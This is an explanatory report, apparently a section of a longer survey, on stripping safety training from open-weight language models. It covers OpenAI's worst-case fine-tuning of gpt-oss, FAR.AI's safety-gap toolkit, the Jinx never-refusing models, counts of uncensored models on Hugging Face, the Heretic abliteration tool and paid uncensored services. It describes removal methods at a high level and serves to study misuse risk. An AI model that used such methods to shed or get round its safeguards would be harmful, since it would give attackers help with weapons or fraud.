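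### How OpenAI tested the worst case

Developers of open-weight models have usually estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refuses unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) objected that this describes only the model as released, which an attacker can change. They therefore tried to find out what a capable attacker could do with gpt-oss before the company decided whether to release it. They used the larger of its two sizes, gpt-oss-120b, and called the procedure malicious fine-tuning.

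They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general ability. They then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they taught it to search the web while answering and trained it on specialist questions from public and private collections. For cybersecurity, they had it practise on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player finds and exploits a weakness in a computer system.

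The 2023 studies were about what someone with $200 and some skill could do. Wallace and colleagues imagined a group with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Such a group could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could retrain one extensively. The researchers imitated this group by using OpenAI's most effective internal training methods.

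The team compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. A fine-tuned gpt-oss that scored no better than o3 would probably be below High too. To estimate marginal risk, the team also tested three open-weight models that anyone could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

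### Biology scores rose, cybersecurity scores barely moved

The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests, which covers tacit knowledge (practical know-how that people rarely write down), and did worse than o3 on the other three. It also passed the estimated expert score on long questions about creating biological threats, where the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

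SecureBio, the organisation behind the influenza hackathon, ran four more biology tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on these, and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. According to the paper's abstract, the fine-tuned model "underperforms" o3, which is more accurate for OpenAI's own tests than for SecureBio's.

Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and adding web browsing. Specialist training seems to have contributed less, although it had more effect than the hackathon's $20 virology training. This is a problem for anyone relying on refusals, because an attacker can get much of the improvement without collecting expert data.

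The original model had never refused a cybersecurity test task, so there were no refusals for training to remove. Training raised its score on professional-level challenges slightly, but the gain could have been due to chance. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3, and none of the models completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers blamed general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, more than a lack of security knowledge. They estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set.

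The comparison with other open models is less conclusive. In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable, but the researchers had not fine-tuned the other three models or given them the same tools. When they compared the original gpt-oss, without browsing, with the other models, at least one of those models scored about as well or better on most tests. Neither comparison shows how a fine-tuned gpt-oss would have done against a DeepSeek or Kimi model fine-tuned equally well, which is what a group choosing a model to misuse would want to know. Wallace and colleagues said they lacked the capacity to train every model. They expected most of the differences in testing to favour gpt-oss, so a model that outscored it was probably more capable.

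The researchers also checked whether changing the pretraining data had worked as a safeguard. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the amount drawn from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction. The reduction therefore seems to have had little effect. The team found this somewhat reassuring, since an attacker might also gain little by adding the biology data back, but acknowledged that they had not tried it.

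### The decision to release gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, had concluded from the tests that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company also judged that the release was unlikely to significantly advance the biological capabilities available in open models.

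The case for releasing gpt-oss became stronger partly because competitors published strong models during the tests. DeepSeek R1-0528 was the main comparison when the tests began, and Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while they were under way. OpenAI wrote that the two newer models had progressed far enough that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art in biology.

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could bring open models to High or beyond even if each added only a little, and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* later cited OpenAI's scores as evidence that open models had nearly caught up with closed ones. On the tacit-knowledge test, gpt-oss-120b scored just 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model, and other leading open models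 did about as well.

It is hard to tell how much the tests influenced OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. In August 2025, the researchers wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". The later conference abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* omits the decision and concludes only that the additional harm from the release is limited. OpenAI has not published a score that would have stopped the release.

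### Outside review without the weights

OpenAI did not release the fine-tuned models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their paper might inform attackers, but believed the benefits of transparency outweighed that risk because they had shared only high-level details of the training.

Withholding the weights gave more protection here than it had for most earlier stripped models. Anyone could cheaply remove the refusals from gpt-oss, so equivalents of a version with only that change would soon have been public. But few people could have repeated the biology training, which used OpenAI's private data and its own training system. Releasing the weights would have let anyone use the result of that training for free.

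Withholding the models also gave outsiders less to check, so OpenAI invited reviewers. One was METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, which worked under a nondisclosure agreement. It received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, on which OpenAI had first tried the procedure. OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table lists eight.

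Some of these changes improved the study. At METR's suggestion, the researchers reported refusals more clearly and added training on faulty laboratory procedures, the task on which earlier models had been furthest from expert level.

However, METR also asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High and did not get them. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but would not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. METR could comment on how hard the researchers had tried to make the model dangerous, but without the thresholds it could not check whether the results had exceeded them. OpenAI also reviewed METR's account before publication and had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

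The missing information was the threshold, which releasing the weights would not have revealed. A release would have let other laboratories run their own biology tests, but SecureBio, an outside organisation, had already taken part in testing without one. A wider group of approved evaluators could also have tested the model under supervision on OpenAI's computers.

OpenAI asked only for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days, and did not ask METR to judge whether releasing gpt-oss was wise. METR's remit also excluded actors with more resources than those in the study. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the weights, unintentionally giving other people a more dangerous model.

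### FAR.AI's measure of the safety gap

OpenAI could examine its own model before release, but other developers had published little testing of this kind. A month earlier, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI had complained in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) that Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not appear to test their open models with the safeguards removed. The FAR.AI team published software that anyone could use to run such tests.

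The toolkit combines two existing ways of removing refusals, fine-tuning and the refusal-direction edit, with tests of the model before and after. Dombrowski and colleagues use it to estimate "effective dangerous capabilities", which depend on both what a model knows and whether it will help:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The toolkit measures accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless but test knowledge related to dangerous work. The toolkit records the option that the model rates most likely, so a refusal does not count as a wrong answer. The compliance rate comes from a separate set of 1,111 openly harmful questions that the team generated with a language model. The safety gap is the difference in effective dangerous capability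 between the stripped model and the original.

The table gives the biology results for Llama 3. Each value in the last three columns is the product of the accuracy and compliance figures that Dombrowski and colleagues published, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Size (parameters) | Accuracy, original | Compliance, original | Capability, original | Capability, fine-tuned | Capability, refusal direction removed |
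|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 3 billion | 66% | 3% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 70 billion | 82% | 18% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.68 | No usable model |

Removing the refusals barely affected accuracy, so the safety training had mostly changed the models' willingness to help rather than their knowledge. With refusals removed, larger models scored higher, partly because they knew more and partly because the fine-tuning worked better on them. It raised compliance to 58% for the smallest model and 80% for the largest.

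Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens with scale. The gap is wider for the largest model than for the smallest, but it does not grow at every step. With either method, it is smaller at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion, because the original 70-billion-parameter model already answered 18% of the harmful questions. A developer could narrow the gap by releasing a model that refuses less. The stripped model's score is more useful than the gap for judging misuse, and that score rose with every increase in size.

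The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, from Alibaba, complied with 74% of the harmful biology questions as released, but only 51% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Its accuracy also fell, so by this measure the fine-tuning meant to remove its safety training made it less dangerous.

The measure is rough. Random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, so a model that complies can score well above zero without relevant knowledge. Multiplying the two figures also assumes that a model is as competent on dangerous requests as on harmless quiz questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the danger. They knew of no benchmark that paired realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, and thought that publishing one could be a serious security risk.

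They also tested the models on 100 trivia questions and had another language model rate the answers. Fine-tuning lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 93% to 70% and the largest model's from 97% to 92%. Removing the refusal direction made almost no difference. This agrees with the mathematics results in *Badllama 3*, where the same edit generally did less damage than fine-tuning.

### Why FAR.AI released tools

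In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, a post announcing the software, FAR.AI argues that standard tools would show how fragile refusals are, let researchers track the safety gap as models grow, and keep the removal methods and tests in one place. It also hopes the tools will encourage better defences, as AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on image-recognition systems, helped researchers make those systems more robust.

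These purposes require the tools more than any particular stripped model. A developer testing a new model before release needs software that works on that model, and a stripped copy of Llama 3 would not help. Published scores would be enough for readers who only wanted to know about Llama 3, but nobody could use them to test a defence invented later.

FAR.AI released the code, the harmful test questions, and a fine-tuning set of 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The paper mentions no release of stripped weights. Dombrowski and colleagues left out answers to the test questions because those could be hazardous. The sample answers printed from the training set are compliant but contain little practical information, whereas good answers to the test questions would have amounted to instructions. This distinction was more useful than the one Qi and colleagues made in 2023, when they withheld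 training data because it was offensive.

The toolkit makes replication easier because it runs both removal methods and searches for suitable training settings automatically. Its users need less skill than someone starting from a research paper. The toolkit paper's impact statement describes only the hope of better evaluations and stronger safeguards. It doesn't discuss the demand for easier methods, a demand that Neel Nanda admitted underestimating.

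The added risk was probably small for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, which already had public uncensored versions, and would be greater for a newly released model. The toolkit was also less useful for very large models. It could not remove safeguards from the 405-billion-parameter Llama on the team's eight-processor machine, so the team wrote a separate procedure for that model. They treated this as a limitation to fix rather than a precaution, and invited others to extend the software.

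### Jinx: public weights, undisclosed method

In *Jinx*, Zhao and Dong (2025) released ten "helpful-only" models, which they define as models that never refuse. Large AI companies use such models internally, for instance to test safeguards, and OpenAI's worst-case study relied on one. Zhao and Dong argued that the lack of such models outside these companies severely limited independent safety research. Eight of their ten models were made from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, one from DeepSeek-R1-0528 and one from gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models.

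Community developers had been publishing uncensored variants of open-weight models since 2023. Zhao and Dong describe Jinx as the first helpful-only variant, but it was not, at least in the sense that matters to a user. They added a set of models in many sizes, each with test scores from before and after its safety training was removed.

The table covers five of the Qwen3 models. Zhao and Dong measured refusals on 100 harmful prompts, with another language model as the judge. The science test is GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions.

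| Model | Refusal rate, before and after | Science score, before and after | Mathematics score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 96% → 0% | 76.5 → 71.8 | 94.2 → 93.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 89% → 0% | 66.9 → 62.6 | 87.1 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 86% → 0% | 60.3 → 59.1 | 81.6 → 81.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84% → 0% | 57.6 → 51.5 | 75.0 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87% → 1% | 52.1 → 49.1 | 74.6 → 61.7 |

The models had almost stopped refusing, but the paper is too generous in describing the other losses as minor. The 14-billion-parameter model lost little, while the 8-billion and 4-billion versions dropped about 12 and 13 points in mathematics. A researcher who compared one of these smaller models with the original would see the effects of general damage as well as the absence of refusals.

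Zhao and Dong gave a public Hugging Face address for the models and mentioned no application or approval process. Their conditions prohibit using Jinx in commercial products or giving end users access to it, and require all research to follow the law and ethical standards. A public download makes these conditions hard to enforce, because Zhao and Dong cannot know who has a copy or what that person does with it. They also cannot recall the models, a limit that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes for all published weights.

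Zhao and Dong justified the release by writing that current open-weight models were not yet capable enough to pose significant risks. They concluded that Jinx was mainly a "laboratory toy" and would not add substantial risk in the real world. They cited OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, which partly supports their claim, since even the more capable gpt-oss-120b stayed below OpenAI's High level after hostile training. But most of the Jinx models came from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. OpenAI had not put those models through the same training, and had warned that its scores for them underestimated their worst-case abilities. A model can also be well below High and still write convincing blackmail messages, one of the tasks in Jinx's examples.

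The Jinx team released the model weights but not the full method. The Jinx paper mentions only a "relatively simple recipe" and does not describe the training data. Yang and colleagues had made the opposite choice in 2023. Withholding the details made replication slightly harder, but releasing the weights made direct misuse very easy.

| Item | OpenAI | FAR.AI | Jinx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped weights | Withheld | No release mentioned | Public |
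| Method | High-level description | Published | Not described |
| Code for removal | No release mentioned | Published | No release mentioned |
| Training data | Sources described, private sets withheld | Published | Not described |
| Test scores | Published | Published | Published |
| Outside review | Three reviewers, including METR and SecureBio | None mentioned | None mentioned |

### Did the research need the Jinx weights?

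Zhao and Dong propose four uses for Jinx. A team could have it write harmful text to train filters on, compare its answers with a safety-trained model's to find failures, study its internal workings, or place it among other models as an uncooperative participant.

Interpretability research is the best reason for sharing weights. Researchers studying how a model represents refusal need to see its activations, which an ordinary chat interface does not show. Different teams' results are also easier to compare if they study exactly the same model. But this only requires sharing the weights with researchers, which gated access could have allowed, and many interpretability researchers could make their own stripped model using the refusal-direction team's public notebook.

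The undisclosed method also makes Jinx less useful for this purpose. Zhao and Dong say it lets researchers observe a model's "authentic behavior" without safety constraints. But they made Jinx by further training models that had already learned to refuse, and a model that has lost its refusals may differ from one that never had them. Without knowing the training data, an outsider cannot tell which internal changes come from removing refusals and which come from other things the model learned. OpenAI also makes its helpful-only models by training refusals away, but it knows what training it used.

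The other three uses mainly require a model's answers. A team building a filter needs examples of harmful text, which it could get from a restricted dataset or from a hosted model that logs requests. Researchers could also use a hosted service to compare two models' answers or run several models together. Such a service would cost the host money and limit how far researchers could customise the model. This would inconvenience a small laboratory but would not prevent the research.

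One counterargument is that restricted access and hosted services favour people with well-known employers, while public weights let a student in any country start work immediately. This is a real benefit, but it is a weaker reason to publish another model without safety training when others are already public. Those existing models also reduce the harm that Jinx could do.

Zhao and Dong did not demonstrate any of the four uses. They reported benchmark scores and a selection of shortened answers, which show that the models comply but not that using them improved a safety study.

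### Evaluations in 2026

By 2026, evaluators could often measure what an open-weight model would do in cybersecurity without removing its safety training. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten open and closed models on 1,290 stages of security work. Five of the seven closed models refused every request to demonstrate or exploit a weakness, even the less risky ones. Among the three open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five times, MiMo V2.6 Pro ten times and GLM 5.3 never. Removing their safety training would have changed very little, and the evaluators had no modified weights to withhold or release.

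Government evaluators took a similar approach to Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI launched on 16 July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model jointly while its weights were still due for release later that month, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Forkast, a trade news site, reported that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for leading US models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Publishing these scores warned defenders about the coming release without giving anyone a more dangerous model.

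Biology is different because some open-weight models do refuse. In *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of refusals in biology, gpt-oss-120b scored highest among the open-weight models at 47.1%, while DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 5.6%. Testing such a model as released can understate its ability, as happened when OpenAI tested gpt-oss on long biology questions. Evaluators therefore still have reason to remove the safety training, but they can do so privately and report the scores.

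Even those scores, like the influenza hackathon, do not compare what a model provides with what ordinary public sources provide, and publishing the stripped weights does not supply that comparison. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism, whose pilot benchmark in CTC Sentinel graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, calls the difference between the two "uplift".

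## The public supply of uncensored models, 2023 to 2026

Community developers were already publishing uncensored variants when the Llama 2-Chat researchers decided to withhold their own models, and by early 2026 Hugging Face had hosted thousands. WizardLM-uncensored, the public model that BadLlama outperformed in 2023, was one of the best known early on. The Dolphin models, from the developer Eric Hartford, lasted longer, and in early 2026 they were still the uncensored family that developers most often built into applications.

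### What the developers were making

People often make an uncensored model by taking an ordinary dataset of questions and answers, deleting the refusals and moral warnings, and training a model on what remains. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites Hartford's 2023 blog post *Uncensored Models* among its sources for this approach. Lin, Li and colleagues found 161 such filtered datasets on or linked to Hugging Face, along with 398 that contained harmful material. Most of the 2023 research teams had used the harmful kind. A filtered dataset may contain nothing dangerous, so a host looking for harmful content would have little reason to remove it.

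Developers usually describe what their models are for, and few advertise criminal uses. Among the 11,598 models that Lin and colleagues classed as uncensored, the most common advertised purpose was general uncensored content (5,056 models), followed by erotic or other adult role-play (3,446), sexual content (2,411) and adult storytelling (2,369). Only 413 mentioned offensive cybersecurity. Some models had more than one purpose, so these counts overlap.

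Lin and colleagues call all of these functions malicious, along with medical advice. That label is too broad, but a model's advertised purpose doesn't limit what it will do. Someone can ask a model built for adult fiction to write a scam email.

### How quickly variants followed a release

Gopal and colleagues reported that an uncensored version of the smallest Llama 2 appeared two days after the model's release in 2023. Volkov counted 20 days between the release of Llama 3 70B in 2024 and a high-quality uncensored version. These are the two best-documented intervals. Zhao and Dong published Jinx, their version of gpt-oss-20b, in the summer of 2025, the same summer that OpenAI released the original.

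These intervals don't show that the work was getting slower. The Llama 2 figure is for the first variant of a small model, whatever its quality, while Volkov was looking for a good version of a model ten times as large.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found that the number of new uncensored models on Hugging Face tended to jump after major open-weight releases. Sokhansanj took this as a sign that developers had established routines for adapting each new model family. Uncensoring a small model takes only minutes, so the delay after a release now probably depends mostly on when someone chooses to do it.

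### Three censuses

Three studies have tried to count uncensored models on Hugging Face. The most recent is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs. It separates original models from compressed copies, which store the weights at lower precision so they can run on an ordinary computer.

| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | March 2022 to 1 July 2025 | Up to 9 September 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
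| How the study found candidates | Mostly keyword searches | Keyword searches | Keyword searches and the full output of 15 prolific accounts |
| How it sorted them | A classifier that used links between models and datasets | Fixed rules applied to each model's description and files | GPT-5 |
| Total | 11,598 models | 8,608 repositories | 12,360 repositories |
| Originals and copies | About three-quarters were compressed copies | Not counted separately | 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merged models and 178 datasets |

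One model can have many repositories (pages of files) on Hugging Face, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between counts. Lin and colleagues' total of 11,598 is more than three times 10a Labs' 3,471, but it includes 8,647 compressed copies. Without those, it falls to about 2,950, compared with 4,018 in the later census for originals and merged models, which combine the weights of several others.

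The studies also disagree about what counts as uncensored. Lin and colleagues include any model without proper safeguards, even if nobody removed them. Their earliest examples date from March 2022, before chat models with trained refusals were common. Their most downloaded model, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that Mistral released without moderation. The ten most downloaded models in their census account for nearly half of all its downloads, and most are general-purpose models from established developers, so their downloads are poor evidence of demand for models without refusals.

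This also helps explain why the download totals are so far apart. Lin and colleagues' average of 15,461 downloads per model works out to about 179 million in total. Sokhansanj found 43 million, slightly more than the 38 million for a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. His 8,608 repositories were a small part of a site that then hosted more than two million models.

### The limits of searching by name

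All three censuses depend heavily on what developers write about their models. Sokhansanj searched for words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered", but also for "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed". This search could include a model trained to narrate fantasy adventures that still refuses harmful requests, and could miss an uncensored model with a plain name and an empty description.

Lin and colleagues tested keyword matching on 2,436 models that they had already labelled as censored or uncensored, and it was right only 74% of the time. Their own method traces a model's ancestry, since a model trained from an uncensored model on a toxic dataset is probably uncensored too, even if its description doesn't mention refusals. It was right about 99% of the time.

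That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers took the correct labels from developers' descriptions rather than from tests of the models. A warning in a description could also mislead the classifier, which counted Meta's safety-trained Llama 3.2 1B as uncensored because Meta had included a disclaimer about risky output. The researchers tested 84 of the models they had classed as uncensored and concluded that all 84 were. But they had found most of their candidates through keyword searches, so they never ran the classifier on many of the models that such searches miss.

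10a Labs had GPT-5 sort 17,727 search results into originals, copies and other categories. GPT-5 rejected 30% as irrelevant, which shows how much a raw search can overcount. Nobody checked a sample of its decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown. When Lin and colleagues gave a similar job to an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, it was right 85% of the time. GPT-5 is probably more accurate, but even a small error rate would mean that hundreds of repositories were misclassified.

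Counting models by label is easier to repeat but narrower. NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024 (published by WXXI News as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*). Both figures include any compressed copies that carry the same label as the originals. The tenfold rise is strong evidence of growth, but part of it may reflect the popularity of the word "abliterated", which nobody used before 2024.

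### Heretic and the rise in production

Lin and colleagues found that monthly additions of uncensored models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. These figures include repackaged copies as well as new models. Sokhansanj found that growth slowed in the summer of 2025 and suggested that developers had fewer notable new models to modify.

The supply of uncensored models then began to grow much faster. In late 2025 the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free program that automates abliteration with a single command. Abliteration grew out of Arditi and colleagues' refusal-direction work and, according to 10a Labs, had previously required some knowledge of a model's internal workings.

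Developers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before Heretic, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. 10a Labs found no Heretic models in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of the original models published that month. The number of accounts that had published at least one original model rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Just under half of Heretic's users published only one model, compared with about 70% of those who used fine-tuning. One account covered 72 model families in 79 days.

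Heretic made production easier, but it doesn't account for the whole increase. Developers used it to make about 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share was typical of the whole period, developers using other methods made about 155 a month, up from an earlier average of 89. That earlier average covers 22 months, so it doesn't show any growth late in that period. Some of Heretic's users would also have removed refusals another way without it.

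Heretic also changed how people make these models. Lin and colleagues, whose data end before its release, identified 548 abliterated models and 1,620 that developers had trained or fine-tuned. By May 2026, abliterated models on Hugging Face outnumbered those made by other methods, according to NCITE, a US counterterrorism research consortium.

### How thoroughly the refusals are gone

Developers apply the label "uncensored" to their own models, and two of the studies tested whether it was accurate. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five originals. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, compared with 19.2% for the originals. His September 2025 preprint gave 74.1% and 18.8%, and 10a Labs quotes the preprint's figure. GPT-5 scored the answers, and its scores matched Sokhansanj's own on 299 of a sample of 300, so the scoring is more reliable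 than phrase matching.

The choice of models is a bigger limitation. Sokhansanj generally took one model from each family, favouring large and recent ones, so 80% isn't an estimate for all 8,608. One of the original models, a small one from DeepSeek, already complied with 39% of the prompts. Size made no consistent difference among the modified models, and some with 14 billion parameters did as well as others with 70 billion.

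The 84 uncensored models that Lin and colleagues tested answered 69% of 55 harmful prompts, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards. They counted refusals by searching for 227 stock phrases taken from scripts that developers use to delete refusals from training data. A model trained on such data might still refuse in other words, so this test may overstate how often some models complied. The uncensored models also scored higher on a separate rating of how harmful the answers were, averaging 4.2 out of 5 compared with 1.9 for the others.

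In both tests, public variants still refused roughly a fifth to a third of harmful requests. The research teams reported refusal rates close to zero for models they had stripped of safety training themselves, though they used different prompts. Compression had little effect in Lin and colleagues' tests, where compressed copies answered 68% of the prompts and the uncompressed models answered 72%.

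Neither test shows whether the answers were correct or useful to a criminal. Most of the uncensored models are also small. In 10a Labs' census, 41% had between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on a laptop or an ordinary graphics card. The number of uncensored models is therefore a poor guide to how many people can get an uncensored copy of the best open-weight model available.

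### What is known about use

Download counts, the most obvious measure of use, don't show how many people use a model. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user, and someone who runs a model on a series of rented computers may download it each time. A company can also download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Sokhansanj could find no download count for 837 of the repositories he studied. Even an accurate count would not show what people asked the model to do.

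The counts are also hard to interpret by type of model, because Sokhansanj's search of model descriptions probably missed many compressed models. He reports that compressed models made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads. However, he also found that one account had 21.5% of all downloads, and 10a Labs identifies that account as the largest publisher of compressed models. The 10.1% figure therefore may not contradict 10a Labs' view that compressed models make uncensored models widely usable.

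10a Labs found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. The largest group, 37%, were general chatbots, and 16% were cybersecurity tools. The company classed 411 projects, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

Lin and colleagues found a much smaller share of malicious projects. Two security professionals reviewed the GitHub projects the team had found and identified 229 that used uncensored models. They judged 14 of these, about 6%, to be malicious, all for adult role-play or storytelling, and most of the rest to be benign. The later date of 10a Labs' data may explain some of the difference, since more offensive security tools may have appeared by 2026. But 10a Labs also counted as malicious any content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could cover a lot of legal material, and it relied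 on an AI classifier that nobody had checked. The 25% is best read as a rough estimate of what developers say they are building.

The number of public projects is even less informative about harm. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like, for an average of seven each. One tool advertised for hacking had 201. A project can be popular without anyone using it in a crime, and a criminal who builds one has no reason to publish it.

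Ease of installation seems to matter more than the number of models available. Dolphin accounted for 30% of the projects, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to its inclusion in the library of Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. Most of that rise came before Heretic was released, as Ollama was becoming easier to use.

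Some commercial websites that run uncensored models have many users. Lin and colleagues confirmed that 52 web applications ran on such models, 37 for adult role-play and ten for hacking or malicious code. Muah.AI, a role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, ran two renamed Dolphin models. Journalists had reported that it held prompts involving child sexual abuse. The service banned these prompts and began removing them, but some users found ways around the rules. The prompts are stronger evidence of harmful use than a download count because they show what people asked for.

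The researchers found 32 listings involving uncensored models on three underground forums. Most promoted applications such as WormGPT, and others taught readers to build their own. WormGPT's sellers said it ran on GPT-J-6B, an early model that had no safety training to remove.

The evidence on terrorism is weaker. WXXI News describes a person in a chat room for Islamic State supporters who claimed to have researched a bombing with an "uncensored" AI. The claim doesn't identify the model or show that its answers were accurate. On a cybercrime forum, one user asked how to get past an AI model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended Heretic.

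Much of what people do with these models leaves no public trace. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found open-source AI running on 175,000 publicly reachable computers in 130 countries, outside the monitoring that commercial platforms provide. That figure includes computers running any open model, not just uncensored ones.

### Hosting rules and removals

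Lin and colleagues treat publishing an uncensored model as a breach of Hugging Face's content policy. They report that Hugging Face didn't search for such models and acted only when users complained. By July 2025, 1,916 of the models in their census, or 16.5%, carried Hugging Face's warning that they were not for all audiences. The researchers sent their findings to Hugging Face and five smaller hosts. Two of the smaller hosts, OpenCSG and WiseModel, promised improvements.

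Little had changed a year later. In November, Stokel-Walker (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, a report for the AI news site Transformer, that in July Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models labelled abliterated, uncensored or heretic. Hugging Face had removed one that its developer marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained. Stokel-Walker questioned how Hugging Face was applying its own policy, and thought the question was more pressing now that Nvidia had bought the company.

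A host can easily justify removing a model that its developer advertises for attacks. A general-purpose uncensored model is harder to judge, because people also use such models for fiction, security testing and research. Hugging Face could avoid judging each model by removing everything with "uncensored" or "abliterated" in its name. But developers could then rename their models, which would make the supply harder for outsiders to measure.

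Deleting an original model also leaves existing copies in place. The originals in 10a Labs' census had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, usually on other people's accounts. One developer's 192 originals had led to about 1,800 compressed copies. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models in their census were also on at least one of five other hosting sites.

10a Labs argues that a host would achieve more by acting against the accounts that repackage models, because three of them had made 52% of the compressed copies. One of the three, which had published 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face with all its models. 10a Labs says that these copies are still available elsewhere, but it doesn't say how many, or whether Hugging Face removed the account or its owner closed it. The case suggests that losing a large account does not end the supply, but it can't show how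 much harder the models became to find. Repackaging is also easy to automate, so other accounts could take over the work.

Gigazine, a Japanese technology news site, reported that a security researcher had scanned more than three million repositories and found malware in five uncensored models. One of them appeared on 14 November 2026 under a name that imitated the work of a prolific developer. An update 12 days later activated the malware, which could steal passwords saved in a browser. Five models are a tiny fraction of the supply, but users have little way of knowing who made an unofficial copy.

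### Commercial services

Companies have also started selling access to uncensored models. Venice.ai, which offers 144 AI models, commissioned Hartford to make an uncensored version of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Venice reported that the model refused only 2.2% of requests. Community developers then made 73 copies of it on Hugging Face, adding a commercial product to the free supply. Venice also sells access to a model made with Heretic.

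Such services were still unusual in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) reports that another company, Abliteration.ai, launched in September 2026. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, customers can use modified versions of models such as GLM-5.3 through a web browser or from their own software. They don't need a powerful computer or any knowledge of how to remove refusals.

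The company's co-founder, whom SC Media identifies only as Devon, says the service lets defenders reproduce an attacker's behaviour and "move as fast as possible". Some cybersecurity firms agree that it is useful for testing defences, while others prefer to fine-tune models themselves. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared abliterated models to "sociopaths" and expected people to use them for harm.

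The defensive argument may be weaker for GLM-5.3, because the original model refused none of CyberDualEval's security tasks. It might refuse other kinds of request.

Like any hosted service, Abliteration.ai could screen its customers and their requests. At launch, it offered a filter that customers could set up themselves and said it was working on preventing violence, but it had no robust identity checks.

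### The argument over open access

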